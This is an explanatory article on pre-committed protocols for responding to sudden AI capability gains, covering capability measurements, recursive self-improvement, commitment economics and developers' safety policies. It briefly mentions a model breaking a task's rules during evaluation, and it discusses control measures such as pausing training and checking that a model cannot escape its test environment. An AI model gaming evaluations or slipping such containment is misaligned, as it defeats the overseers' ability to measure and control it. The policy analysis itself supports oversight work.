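# Pre-committed response protocols for rapid AI capability jumps, and how tabletop exercises test them

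## What a capability jump is and what a response protocol does

A pre-committed response protocol is a plan that an AI developer or a government commits to in advance, for use if it learns that an AI system can do far more than expected. The plan specifies a trigger, which is an observable condition such as a test result, and the actions that follow, who may order them, their deadlines, and the conditions for resuming normal work. Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models have published partial versions of such plans since 2023. One way to test a plan is a tabletop exercise, a facilitated discussion in which people, usually in their own roles, decide how to respond to a fictional event as it unfolds.

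A capability jump, the event that triggers a response protocol, is a gain in what AI systems can do that is large relative to the time an organisation needs to assess it and decide what to do. Whether a gain counts as a jump therefore depends on the organisation as much as on the model. The same gain may be routine for a laboratory team that tests its models every week but a jump for a ministry whose advisers meet once a quarter.

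A jump can first appear as a single test result far above forecast. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave an example in May 2026 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored well above the trend that AISI had fitted to earlier models on hacking tasks. A later checkpoint (a saved version of a model) of Mythos Preview then completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer that tests only at each new release would miss a gain like this. In September 2026, the head of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how efficiently AI systems learn in unfamiliar puzzle environments, called OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "a meaningful step change". Yet Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on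 the foundation's test with software specific to OpenAI and 62.7% with the neutral version, so the size of the step depends on the set-up.

A change in the rate of progress is harder to notice, because no single day's result stands out. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help with the research accounted for most of the speed-up. Going by the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the assessment took longer than the interval between models, and Anthropic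 finished training at least one more internal model while METR was still collecting evidence.

The same disclosure was a different kind of surprise for everyone outside Anthropic. Rival developers and governments learned that the company held three unreleased models better than any the public had seen. An organisation in their position cannot test the model or stop its training. It can change its own plans, ask questions, or warn others, but it must decide using evidence that someone else selected. In this case, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

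### The measured pace and the cost of delay

The most widely cited measure of pace is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs an AI model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. It describes how hard a task is, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as how long a model can work alone.

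METR (2026) published a revised series in January 2026, in which the doubling time depends on where the fit begins: 196.5 days from 2019, 130.8 days from 2023 and 88.6 days from 2024. AISI keeps a separate series for hacking tasks, at 80% reliability. It estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and revised its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. AISI also used METR's data to estimate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

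What these figures mean for an organisation depends on how long it takes to act. If a measure doubles every *d* months, then during a delay of *t* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*)

With a four-month doubling time, six months between reviews allows one and a half doublings, or growth by a factor of about 2.8 (2^1.5). At METR's fastest estimate, growth over the same interval is a factor of about 4.2.

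| Reading | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7× |
| METR, software tasks, fit from 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.9× |
| AISI, hacking tasks, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4× |
| METR, software tasks, fit from 2023 | 130.8 days | 2.6× |
| AISI on METR's data, with Mythos Preview | 4 months | 2.8× |
| METR, software tasks, fit from 2024 | 88.6 days | 4.2× |

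The formula can also be used to find how long an organisation can wait between reviews. If it wants the measure to grow by no more than half in that time, it can wait *d* × log₂(1.5), which is about ten weeks at a four-month doubling time and about seven and a half weeks at 88.6 days. METR says that one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks, so testing alone uses up part of that time. If the pace doubles, *d* halves and the growth factor is squared, so the factor for a six-month wait rises from 2.8 to 8.

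All of these doubling times are uncertain. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026, and its interval for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration in those months might be a statistical artefact. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model broke the task's rules.

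Progress looks less dramatic on the Capabilities Index from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks. On that index, the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version, the rate has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. These results differ partly because they include different models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models can still argue for a steady rate with a single jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased models make this argument hard to maintain. A government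 that tracks only public releases may therefore see slower progress than the developer it oversees.

The harm a model could do depends on the particular skill, who has access, and the defences it would meet, so a model that handles tasks 2.8 times as long is not necessarily 2.8 times as dangerous. AISI's simulated networks were small and undefended, and AISI says its results leave open how the same skills would fare against defended systems. METR's companion study of Anthropic, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), treats capability and risk separately. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR made that judgement almost four months after the date it concerned.

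### Whether jumps will be abrupt

Researchers disagree about whether AI progress will stay smooth enough for reviews to keep up. Until recently, the evidence suggested it would. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the year's progress had been somewhat faster than before but without "very large jumps", even though developers had greatly enlarged their training runs.

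The argument for abrupt jumps rests on a feedback loop, usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). If AI systems do a large share of the coding and experiments behind the next model, that model arrives sooner and does a larger share of the work on its successor. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round leaves less time to check a model before it helps build another, which is the consequence that matters most for a response protocol. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites some economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

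Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how strong the loop already is. She works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Capability grows through better algorithms and more computing power, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. If algorithms alone account for a doubling of overall progress, algorithmic progress must be perhaps two to three times as fast as before. That progress depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, using a standard production function in which progress varies with the square root of each. Labour must then have become four to nine times as productive. She raises this to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and the human workforce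 grows no faster than before. If the acceleration compounds from there, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

The reasoning is clear, but its numbers are uncertain. Giving labour a larger weight in the production function would lower the required uplift. Cotra notes that her tenfold figure fits the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report for themselves, but the staff figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR calls such self-reports hard to interpret. METR would not be surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3 times or 3 times. It saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within twelve months, but said it was not confident in that assessment.

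There is also good evidence from late 2026 that no self-sustaining loop exists yet. METR attributed the acceleration mainly to AI assistance, with people still directing the research, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he summarized METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could by default speed up further.

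OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. Its agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, but its researchers credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real research tasks its agents finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. METR has begun to test judgement directly, in work published on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*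 (2026).

The disagreement is about whether each round of AI help speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. One year at double pace cannot settle this, because a one-time speedup and the start of compounding growth look alike over twelve months. Planners don't have to wait for the answer, because even smooth growth with a four-month doubling time is too fast for a body that decides twice a year, and compounding would leave it even less time.

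### The parts of a protocol

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs the same ten simulated break-ins against every checkpoint of a model in training. It expects the next checkpoint to complete two, but on a Friday evening that checkpoint completes seven. Under the developer's protocol, if a checkpoint completes five or more, the head of safety or a named deputy must suspend the training run and cut the model's internet access the same day, without seeking anyone's consent. The chief executive and a board committee must be told within 24 hours. Training resumes once an outside tester has repeated the measurements, the security team has shown that the model cannot leave its test environment, and both the head of safety and the committee have signed off.

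The trigger is the score of five. The action is to suspend the run and cut the connection, and the authority is the right of the head of safety or the deputy to order both. The restart condition consists of the outside test, the security check and the two signatures. Without the trigger, the staff would spend the weekend debating whether a score of seven is alarming. Without a named authority, nobody would act on the result until somebody was willing to take responsibility for the cost of idle computers. The restart condition is the easiest part to forget because nobody needs it on the first day, but without one the developer has to decide the conditions for resuming while its competitors continue training.

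Existing policies contain much of this. In 2023 METR proposed frontier safety policies, which are developers' published rules for severe risks, and the first one appeared that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the policies rest on if-then commitments, under which work stops if a model has a stated capability and the stated safeguards are not in place. Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. METR's list of nine common elements has no separate entry for restarting, but a halt due to missing safeguards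 implies that work may resume once they exist.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) credits the leading developers' policies with clear triggers and named decision bodies. But he criticizes them for covering only what one company does with its own model and giving little guidance on acting together with other laboratories, cloud providers or governments once prevention has failed. The policies therefore largely fail to cover a surprise jump by a rival. The one provision he describes for that case, from Anthropic, allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them.

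A tabletop exercise tests a plan like the invented one with the people who would have to carry it out. The facilitator announces the seven break-ins, then introduces injects, which are new pieces of information that force a decision: the head of safety is on a flight, the deputy left the company last month, and an engineer thinks two of the seven successes came from a fault in the test.

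## Why decide before the event

Instead of adopting a protocol, a developer could wait for an alarming result and then decide how to respond. By that point it would know which model and skill the result concerned, how good the evidence was, and what its competitors were doing. A developer that writes its plan months earlier lacks that knowledge, so deciding early needs other advantages to justify it.

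Deciding before the event saves time. A committee that starts without a plan on the day of the result may still be arguing about its remit when the next checkpoint is ready. Some safeguards also take too long to build if work starts only after the result. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 on the idea behind frontier safety policies, makes this point in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company that wants to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, or to stop users from talking the model out of its refusals, needs staff and research that it cannot acquire in a few days. Karnofsky has a stake in the subject because he is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in January 2025.

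Judgement also gets worse once there is something to lose. Before training, a pause is only part of a plan, but afterwards it means withholding a product that customers are waiting for. The people who assess the danger also work alongside the people who built the model. These pressures can skew the assessment even if nobody lies. In the example of the ten simulated break-ins, an engineer suspects that two of the seven successes came from a faulty test. The engineer may be right, but nobody would have looked so hard for faults if the score had been two, as expected. If the trigger was set at five in advance, the dispute makes no difference, because the other five successes are enough to meet it.

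A plan also helps people act together when they have different managers and different views of the risk. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes what it took for Anthropic to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Engineers had to build cheap filters into the production systems, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partner companies had to run the same filters on their own platforms. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached its present robustness without something very like its written policy. This is an insider's judgement, made without comparison to another company, and he is unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort.

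The remaining argument concerns people who plan around what they expect the developer to do. Economists worked it out decades ago, for governments.

### Time inconsistency and credible promises

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that deciding case by case can fail even if the decision-maker is unbiased, well informed and in no hurry. Suppose the best outcome is that nobody builds houses on a flood plain, so the government announces that it will not pay for dams and levees there. Once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is worth the money. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. Paying is the right decision by then, but the result is worse than if the government had been unable to pay. A plan like this, which is best at the start but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, is called time-inconsistent.

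The two-period version shows where the loss comes from. Let *π*₁ and *π*₂ be the policies in the two periods, *x*₁ and *x*₂ the decisions that people make, and *S* the value of the outcome. People look ahead, so *x*₁ depends on the policy they expect later. A policymaker who decides in the second period treats *x*₁ as settled and chooses *π*₂ so that

(∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*π*₂) + ∂*S*/∂*π*₂ = 0

A policymaker who plans from the start adds a further term to the left side:

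(∂*x*₁/∂*π*₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)]

This term is the effect of the expected policy on what people do beforehand. The two policies agree only if it is zero, either because expectations do not change behaviour or because the change does not matter.

In an AI company, *x*₁ could be a security team's work in spring, and *π*₂ the decision in autumn to release a model or hold it back. If the model is finished in autumn and the safeguards are not, release may well look best. A team that expects this will spend the spring on something else. If the team believes the company's promise to hold the model back, it will work on the safeguards instead, and if that work succeeds, the company never has to hold the model back. Karnofsky calls this a forcing function. He thinks a public standard that the company would be embarrassed to miss is enough, even without an ironclad promise.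 A protocol can have this effect only if people know about it.

According to the committee for the economics Nobel Prize (2004), Kydland and Prescott's analysis applies to decisions such as setting tax rates and monetary policy. Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules, so that any departure would be obvious, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress might pass rules that take effect only after two years. An AI developer can also adopt simple rules but can hardly wait that long for them to take effect, because with a four-month doubling time, the time horizon would grow 64-fold in two years.

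A pre-committed response works only if others believe the promise. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes how a buyer who values a house at $20,000 could convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes the claim true by signing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so a seller who knows of the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

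Schelling's conditions for commitment in bargaining also apply to AI policies. The seller must see the buyer's commitment, or the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. If a third party holds the buyer to the commitment, that party must not be easy to reach, because the seller could pay for the buyer's release. If the buyer pledges his reputation, the public must be able to observe both the promise and the outcome. If both sides commit to incompatible positions, they cannot reach a deal.

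A published safety policy meets the first condition but does poorly on the others if the company can rewrite it and the public never learns the test results. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company has not committed to a pause if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that his earlier writing had always allowed for escape clauses and had looked to regulation to make commitments binding. This is fair to his record, but he was conceding that the voluntary promise was weaker than many readers had thought.

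### How much freedom to leave

These arguments support removing choice altogether. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied how much choice to remove when the person who decides later is tempted but also knows something useful.

In the model, a person divides a sum between spending now, *c*, and saving, *k*. When it is time to choose, she learns *θ*, a measure of how much she needs the money now, which nobody else can check. Her earlier self wants her to maximise *θU*(*c*) + *W*(*k*), where *U* and *W* measure the value of spending and saving. Her later self maximises *θU*(*c*) + *βW*(*k*), with *β* below 1, so she gives the future too little weight, and a smaller *β* means a stronger temptation to spend. The earlier self cannot pay or fine the later one and can only rule out some options in advance.

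Amador and colleagues prove that the best list always includes a minimum level of saving. A tempted person with need *θ* chooses exactly as an untempted person with need *θ*/*β* would. If *θ*/*β* is greater than any possible need, no real need could justify the choice, so nothing is lost by forbidding it. Below that point, a request to spend more may be genuine, so freedom has some value. The best minimum still starts to restrict choices at a slightly lower need than that point, and it rises as temptation grows.

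Whether the minimum is the whole of the best rule depends on how likely the different levels of need are. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of *θ* and *f* its density, then

*G*(*θ*) = *F*(*θ*) + (1 − *β*)*θf*(*θ*)

must never decrease up to the level of need at which the minimum starts to bind. For a smooth density, this means that *θf*′/*f* must be at least −(2 − *β*)/(1 − *β*). At *β* = 0.5 the bound is −3, so the density may fall by at most about 3% for each 1% rise in need. At *β* = 0.9 the bound is −11, which many more distributions satisfy. A simple limit is therefore most likely to be the best rule when temptation is modest. Where the condition fails, a more complicated rule does better, for example one that also forbids some choices in the middle of the range.

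Sometimes the best rule leaves no discretion. Suppose there are only two levels of need, ordinary and urgent, and the urgent one is 1.5 times the ordinary one. If *β* is below two thirds, the best rule prescribes the same choice in both cases, because a person with the ordinary need would always claim to have the urgent one.

The paper applies the result to governments that like to spend and derives a spending cap. For an AI developer, spending corresponds to speed and saving to caution, so the equivalent rule is a minimum standard of safeguards that managers are free to exceed.

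The model assumes that nobody can verify the need. If an outsider could, the rule could depend on the true need and there would be no trade-off, so a developer that submits to independent testing can safely keep more flexibility. The model also assumes that the need has an upper limit. Without one, full freedom can be the best policy, since there may always be an honest case for going further. A developer that says a reckless rival could justify almost any speed is in effect denying that limit. Halac and Yared extend the model to shocks that persist over time, which suits AI better because a capability that appears one month is still there the next.

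### How strong a warning has to be

A minimum standard does not settle how sure a developer must be before it stops work. Suppose it gives probability *p* to a warning being real. If it acts and the warning is false, it pays *C*, the cost of a false alarm. If it does nothing and the warning is real, it suffers *L*, the loss that timely action would have avoided. On average, doing nothing costs *pL* and acting costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting is cheaper when

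*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

With *C* = 1 and *L* = 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so the developer should stop even when it is about 98% likely that nothing is wrong. Few managers would find that decision easy to defend during the event, which is a good reason to agree on *C* and *L* beforehand.

If delay halves the loss that action can still avoid, *L* falls to 25 and the threshold rises to 1/26, or about 3.8%. A developer with a 3% belief in the danger should have acted on the first day. A week later, with the same belief, it can soundly argue for carrying on because less of the harm is preventable, even though the danger may have grown. A team that recalculates every week can therefore decide against a pause that was justified earlier, without making an arithmetic error.

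The same numbers also determine when better evidence is worth waiting for. If a perfect test would give its result only after half of the avoidable loss had occurred, the expected loss from waiting for it would be 25*p*, compared with 1 − *p* from acting now. Acting now is therefore better whenever *p* is above 3.8%.

| Situation | *C* | *L* | Act when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt action | 1 | 50 | 2.0% |
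| Delay halves the avoidable loss | 1 | 25 | 3.8% |
| A false alarm costs five times as much | 5 | 50 | 9.1% |
| The developer counts a tenth of the loss | 1 | 5 | 16.7% |

The last row matters because a developer bears most of the cost of its own pause, while much of the loss would fall on the public. It also applies to a developer that counts the whole loss but expects a rival to cause nine tenths of the harm anyway.

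The formula has several limitations. It gives no way to find *p*, and few groups can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 4% chance, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold. It also treats each warning in isolation. If a developer acts on warnings that it believes have a 2% chance of being real, and that estimate is accurate, 49 in 50 will be false alarms, and people stop listening after a few of them. The formula allows only two choices, but a developer might have others, such as cutting a model's internet access while letting training continue. Finally, if *L* is unlimited, as some people think it is for human extinction, the threshold drops to zero and any rumour would justify a halt.

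Karnofsky (2024) makes a similar comparison of costs in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. He argues that safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications. He therefore looks for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

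### If-then commitments

Karnofsky's if-then commitments apply this reasoning to one capability at a time. The example in his Carnegie Endowment paper is advice on weapons of mass destruction. A model has the "tripwire" capability if its interactive advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. He suggests that a chance above 10% might count as substantial.

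The developer may offer a model with this capability only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. It may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once there are signs that the tripwire is near.

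He presents the scheme as a way to prepare for severe risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. A model that lacks the capability needs testing but no costly safeguards. People who disagree about when the capability will arrive can also accept the same promise, because those who expect it soon expect the safeguards soon, and sceptics expect to pay for little more than the tests.

The value of deciding in advance depends on the tests that trigger the response. Most of these tests are easier than the real task, so a model's failure is reassuring, but passing is only weak evidence that the model is capable of it. Karnofsky therefore recommends starting safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is close. This buffer makes it more likely that safeguards will be in place in time, but it also means that some models will carry safeguards they did not need. Anthropic switched on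 stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The decision can still be right despite this, because even a low probability of an attack justifies safeguards if their burden is small compared with the harm an attack would do. But it does mean that nobody could tell, even afterwards, whether the safeguards had been needed. The commitment exempts only models that tests can show don't need them, and the number of such models may be shrinking.

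### The case for discretion

A rule written today has to name the right danger, test and safeguard for a system that does not yet exist. Anthropic defined its early safety levels in detail but left the later ones open because, it explained in 2026, the correct safeguards for models several generations away were harder to specify. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compares AI with nuclear power, where regulators can quantify a limited set of accidents that damage a reactor core. AI developers have no such list for future models, no incident statistics and no proven safety programmes to copy.

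A rule set in advance is still binding if it turns out to be a bad one. Karnofsky, defending Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to loosen its own commitments, says rigid promises can do harm as well as good. He thinks the company's security standard concentrated effort on a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave its systems, and worries that routine improvements against a wider range of attacks suffered. Staff who find a rule unreasonable may also follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

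Rules can also bias the evidence they depend on. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The research organisation GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports the company's argument that this gave it an incentive not to make the declaration. A commitment therefore shifts some of the pressure towards motivated reasoning from the decision to the measurement. For example, a team whose protocol takes effect after five break-ins has a strong incentive to argue that the fifth should not count.

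These are serious objections, and the first has no complete answer. But we would expect the same objections from a company that had simply grown tired of its promise. A manager will give the same reasons for dropping a rule whether he has learned that it is bad or is tempted to break a good one, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Amador and colleagues model this situation, and in their model the best policy keeps some limit even though the person it binds knows more than the person who set it.

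### Rules that leave some room

The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that fix one course of action from rules that prescribe different responses to different circumstances. A response protocol is the second kind, and the people who write it can make it even more flexible.

A protocol can start a pause automatically when a test reaches the trigger and let a named person cancel it by giving reasons in writing. This saves time and lets someone stop a pause that makes no sense. However, that person can still be tempted to cancel a pause that is needed.

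Limits on the override can help with that. METR's original proposal, which Karnofsky quotes, would let a developer continue past its own limits if it believed that other companies' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other remedies. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe. Few executives would make that statement lightly, so using the exception carries a penalty of the kind Schelling described. But AI developers normally have a rival close behind, so the exception could cover almost every situation unless someone outside the company decides when it applies.

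An expiry date limits the damage from a mistaken rule, because the rule lapses unless its authors renew it. This fits Karnofsky's advice to publish imperfect commitments early and revise them often. Frequent revision would be harder for legislators, since every change to a law opens a new political fight. It is unclear how long the term should be. At a four-month doubling time, a rule that lasts a year has to cover eightfold growth. If the term is three months, the security team may expect the rule to lapse before the model is ready, and so have no incentive to prepare.

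The minimum-savings result suggests letting managers act more cautiously than the protocol requires at any time, on suspicion alone, but requiring outside consent before they act less cautiously. Managers could then respond to dangers that the protocol's triggers don't cover. This would help less with a rule that wastes effort on the wrong safeguard, because the rule would stay in force until someone outside the company agreed to drop it.

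## How a jump is measured and turned into a trigger

In the example of the ten simulated break-ins, the developer suspends training when a checkpoint completes five. To set that rule, it had to choose a test, a score, a number of attempts and the test dates. It also needs a rule for ambiguous results. On the day of the alarm, it will have to settle anything it left open.

### Choosing a measure

A measure is useful for a trigger only if it still works at the level where the danger starts. METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, and estimating it requires some tasks that the model usually fails. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, its time horizon lies beyond the longest of them, and the estimate depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve. METR's ceiling was 16 hours in May 2026, so a trigger at 8 hours would have been workable, but METR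 could not have reliably measured whether a model had reached a trigger at 100 hours.

This is a problem for one proposal to fix OpenAI's rules. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a LessWrong post, recommends a halt when METR's 50% horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours, or about twenty times METR's ceiling. The threshold is clear, but measuring it would first require someone to build tasks that long and pay skilled people to spend months on each.

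Karnofsky suggests "limit evals", the hardest tests that a developer could in principle run and use for a decision. In one, the model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as producing a chemical or biological weapon. A model that passed would have shown something close to the dangerous ability. Karnofsky wants these tests as a backstop in case capabilities advance quickly, and as a standard for simpler tests. Failing a simpler test should be strong evidence that the model would also fail the limit eval. But a trial with amateurs would be hard to fit between two checkpoints, so the routine trigger still has to use the simpler test.

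OpenAI has proposed a measure that involves no tasks. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues for tracking how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Models process text in small pieces called tokens. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

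log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

A lower score means better prediction. On OpenAI's main dataset, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model, which scored about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the score uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, these models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no first limit or date.

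Perplexity can still register improvement after a model gets every question on a test right, but it would have missed one of the largest recent gains. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because progress in that period came from training after the prediction stage and from models that reason step by step. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, since each company uses its own data and its own way of cutting text into tokens. Pachocki concedes both points. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, accordingly proposes thresholds that use perplexity alongside other evaluations. A company could already use the score as an early warning when comparing its own models, but a limit shared across companies would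 first need a shared dataset.

### Scores, margins and test dates

The number of attempts matters as much as the passing score. Suppose the trigger is five successful break-ins out of ten. A checkpoint with the expected ability, which completes each break-in with probability 20%, will set off the trigger by luck about 3% of the time. In 38% of tests, however, the trigger will miss a checkpoint whose success rate has jumped to 50%. With forty attempts and a trigger at fourteen successes, both error rates fall to about 2%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and equally hard, which real break-ins are not, so the true gain from more attempts would be smaller.

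The trigger also has to sit below the dangerous level, because the model keeps improving while people test it and prepare. The growth formula from the first section gives the size of this margin. If a developer tests every *τ* months and needs a further *r* months to finish the tests and install safeguards, the margin should be at least

2^((*τ* + *r*)/*d*)

where *d* is again the doubling time in months. With a four-month doubling time and one month to respond, quarterly tests call for a margin of 2 and half-yearly tests for a margin of 3.4. A developer that tests less often therefore needs a wider margin.

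Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months and a 6× buffer in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. The tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the numerical buffer and moved to less frequent testing, with a full assessment required after effective compute grew fourfold or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large a buffer had to be, and the three-month schedule made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

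These reasons came from experience. In its review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the 6× buffer. A rushed test that underrates a model is dangerous because it gives false reassurance. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

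The decision was easier to defend in 2024 than it would be now. A sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months if effective compute grows ninefold a year, the rate the current policy uses as an example. If the pace doubles, the buffer lasts less than five months, and a company testing every six months could use it all up between tests. If effective compute was measured correctly, the fourfold rule would have guarded against this by requiring a test after about four months.

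Under its current policy, Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as they were up to 30 days before publication. It must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The 30 days start only when the company reaches that conclusion, however long that takes.

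### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated research and development. One is that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic defines this as within a factor of five, so an AI workforce that cost four times as much as the staff would count.

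Full substitution is a demanding test. A model that did 95% of the work would not meet it, yet if the remaining 5% were the only part that took time, research could run up to twenty times as fast. The policy therefore also has a speed test. Anthropic must observe or expect aggregate AI capabilities to advance at double the earlier rate, and it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also look likely to lead to still greater acceleration. If *r* is the rate of progress, the first condition is

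*r* ≥ 2 × max(*r*₀, *r*₁)

where *r*₀ is the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and *r*₁ is the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. The three generations prevent one lucky release from raising the bar, but they also mean that the baseline comes from a period that is receding into the past.

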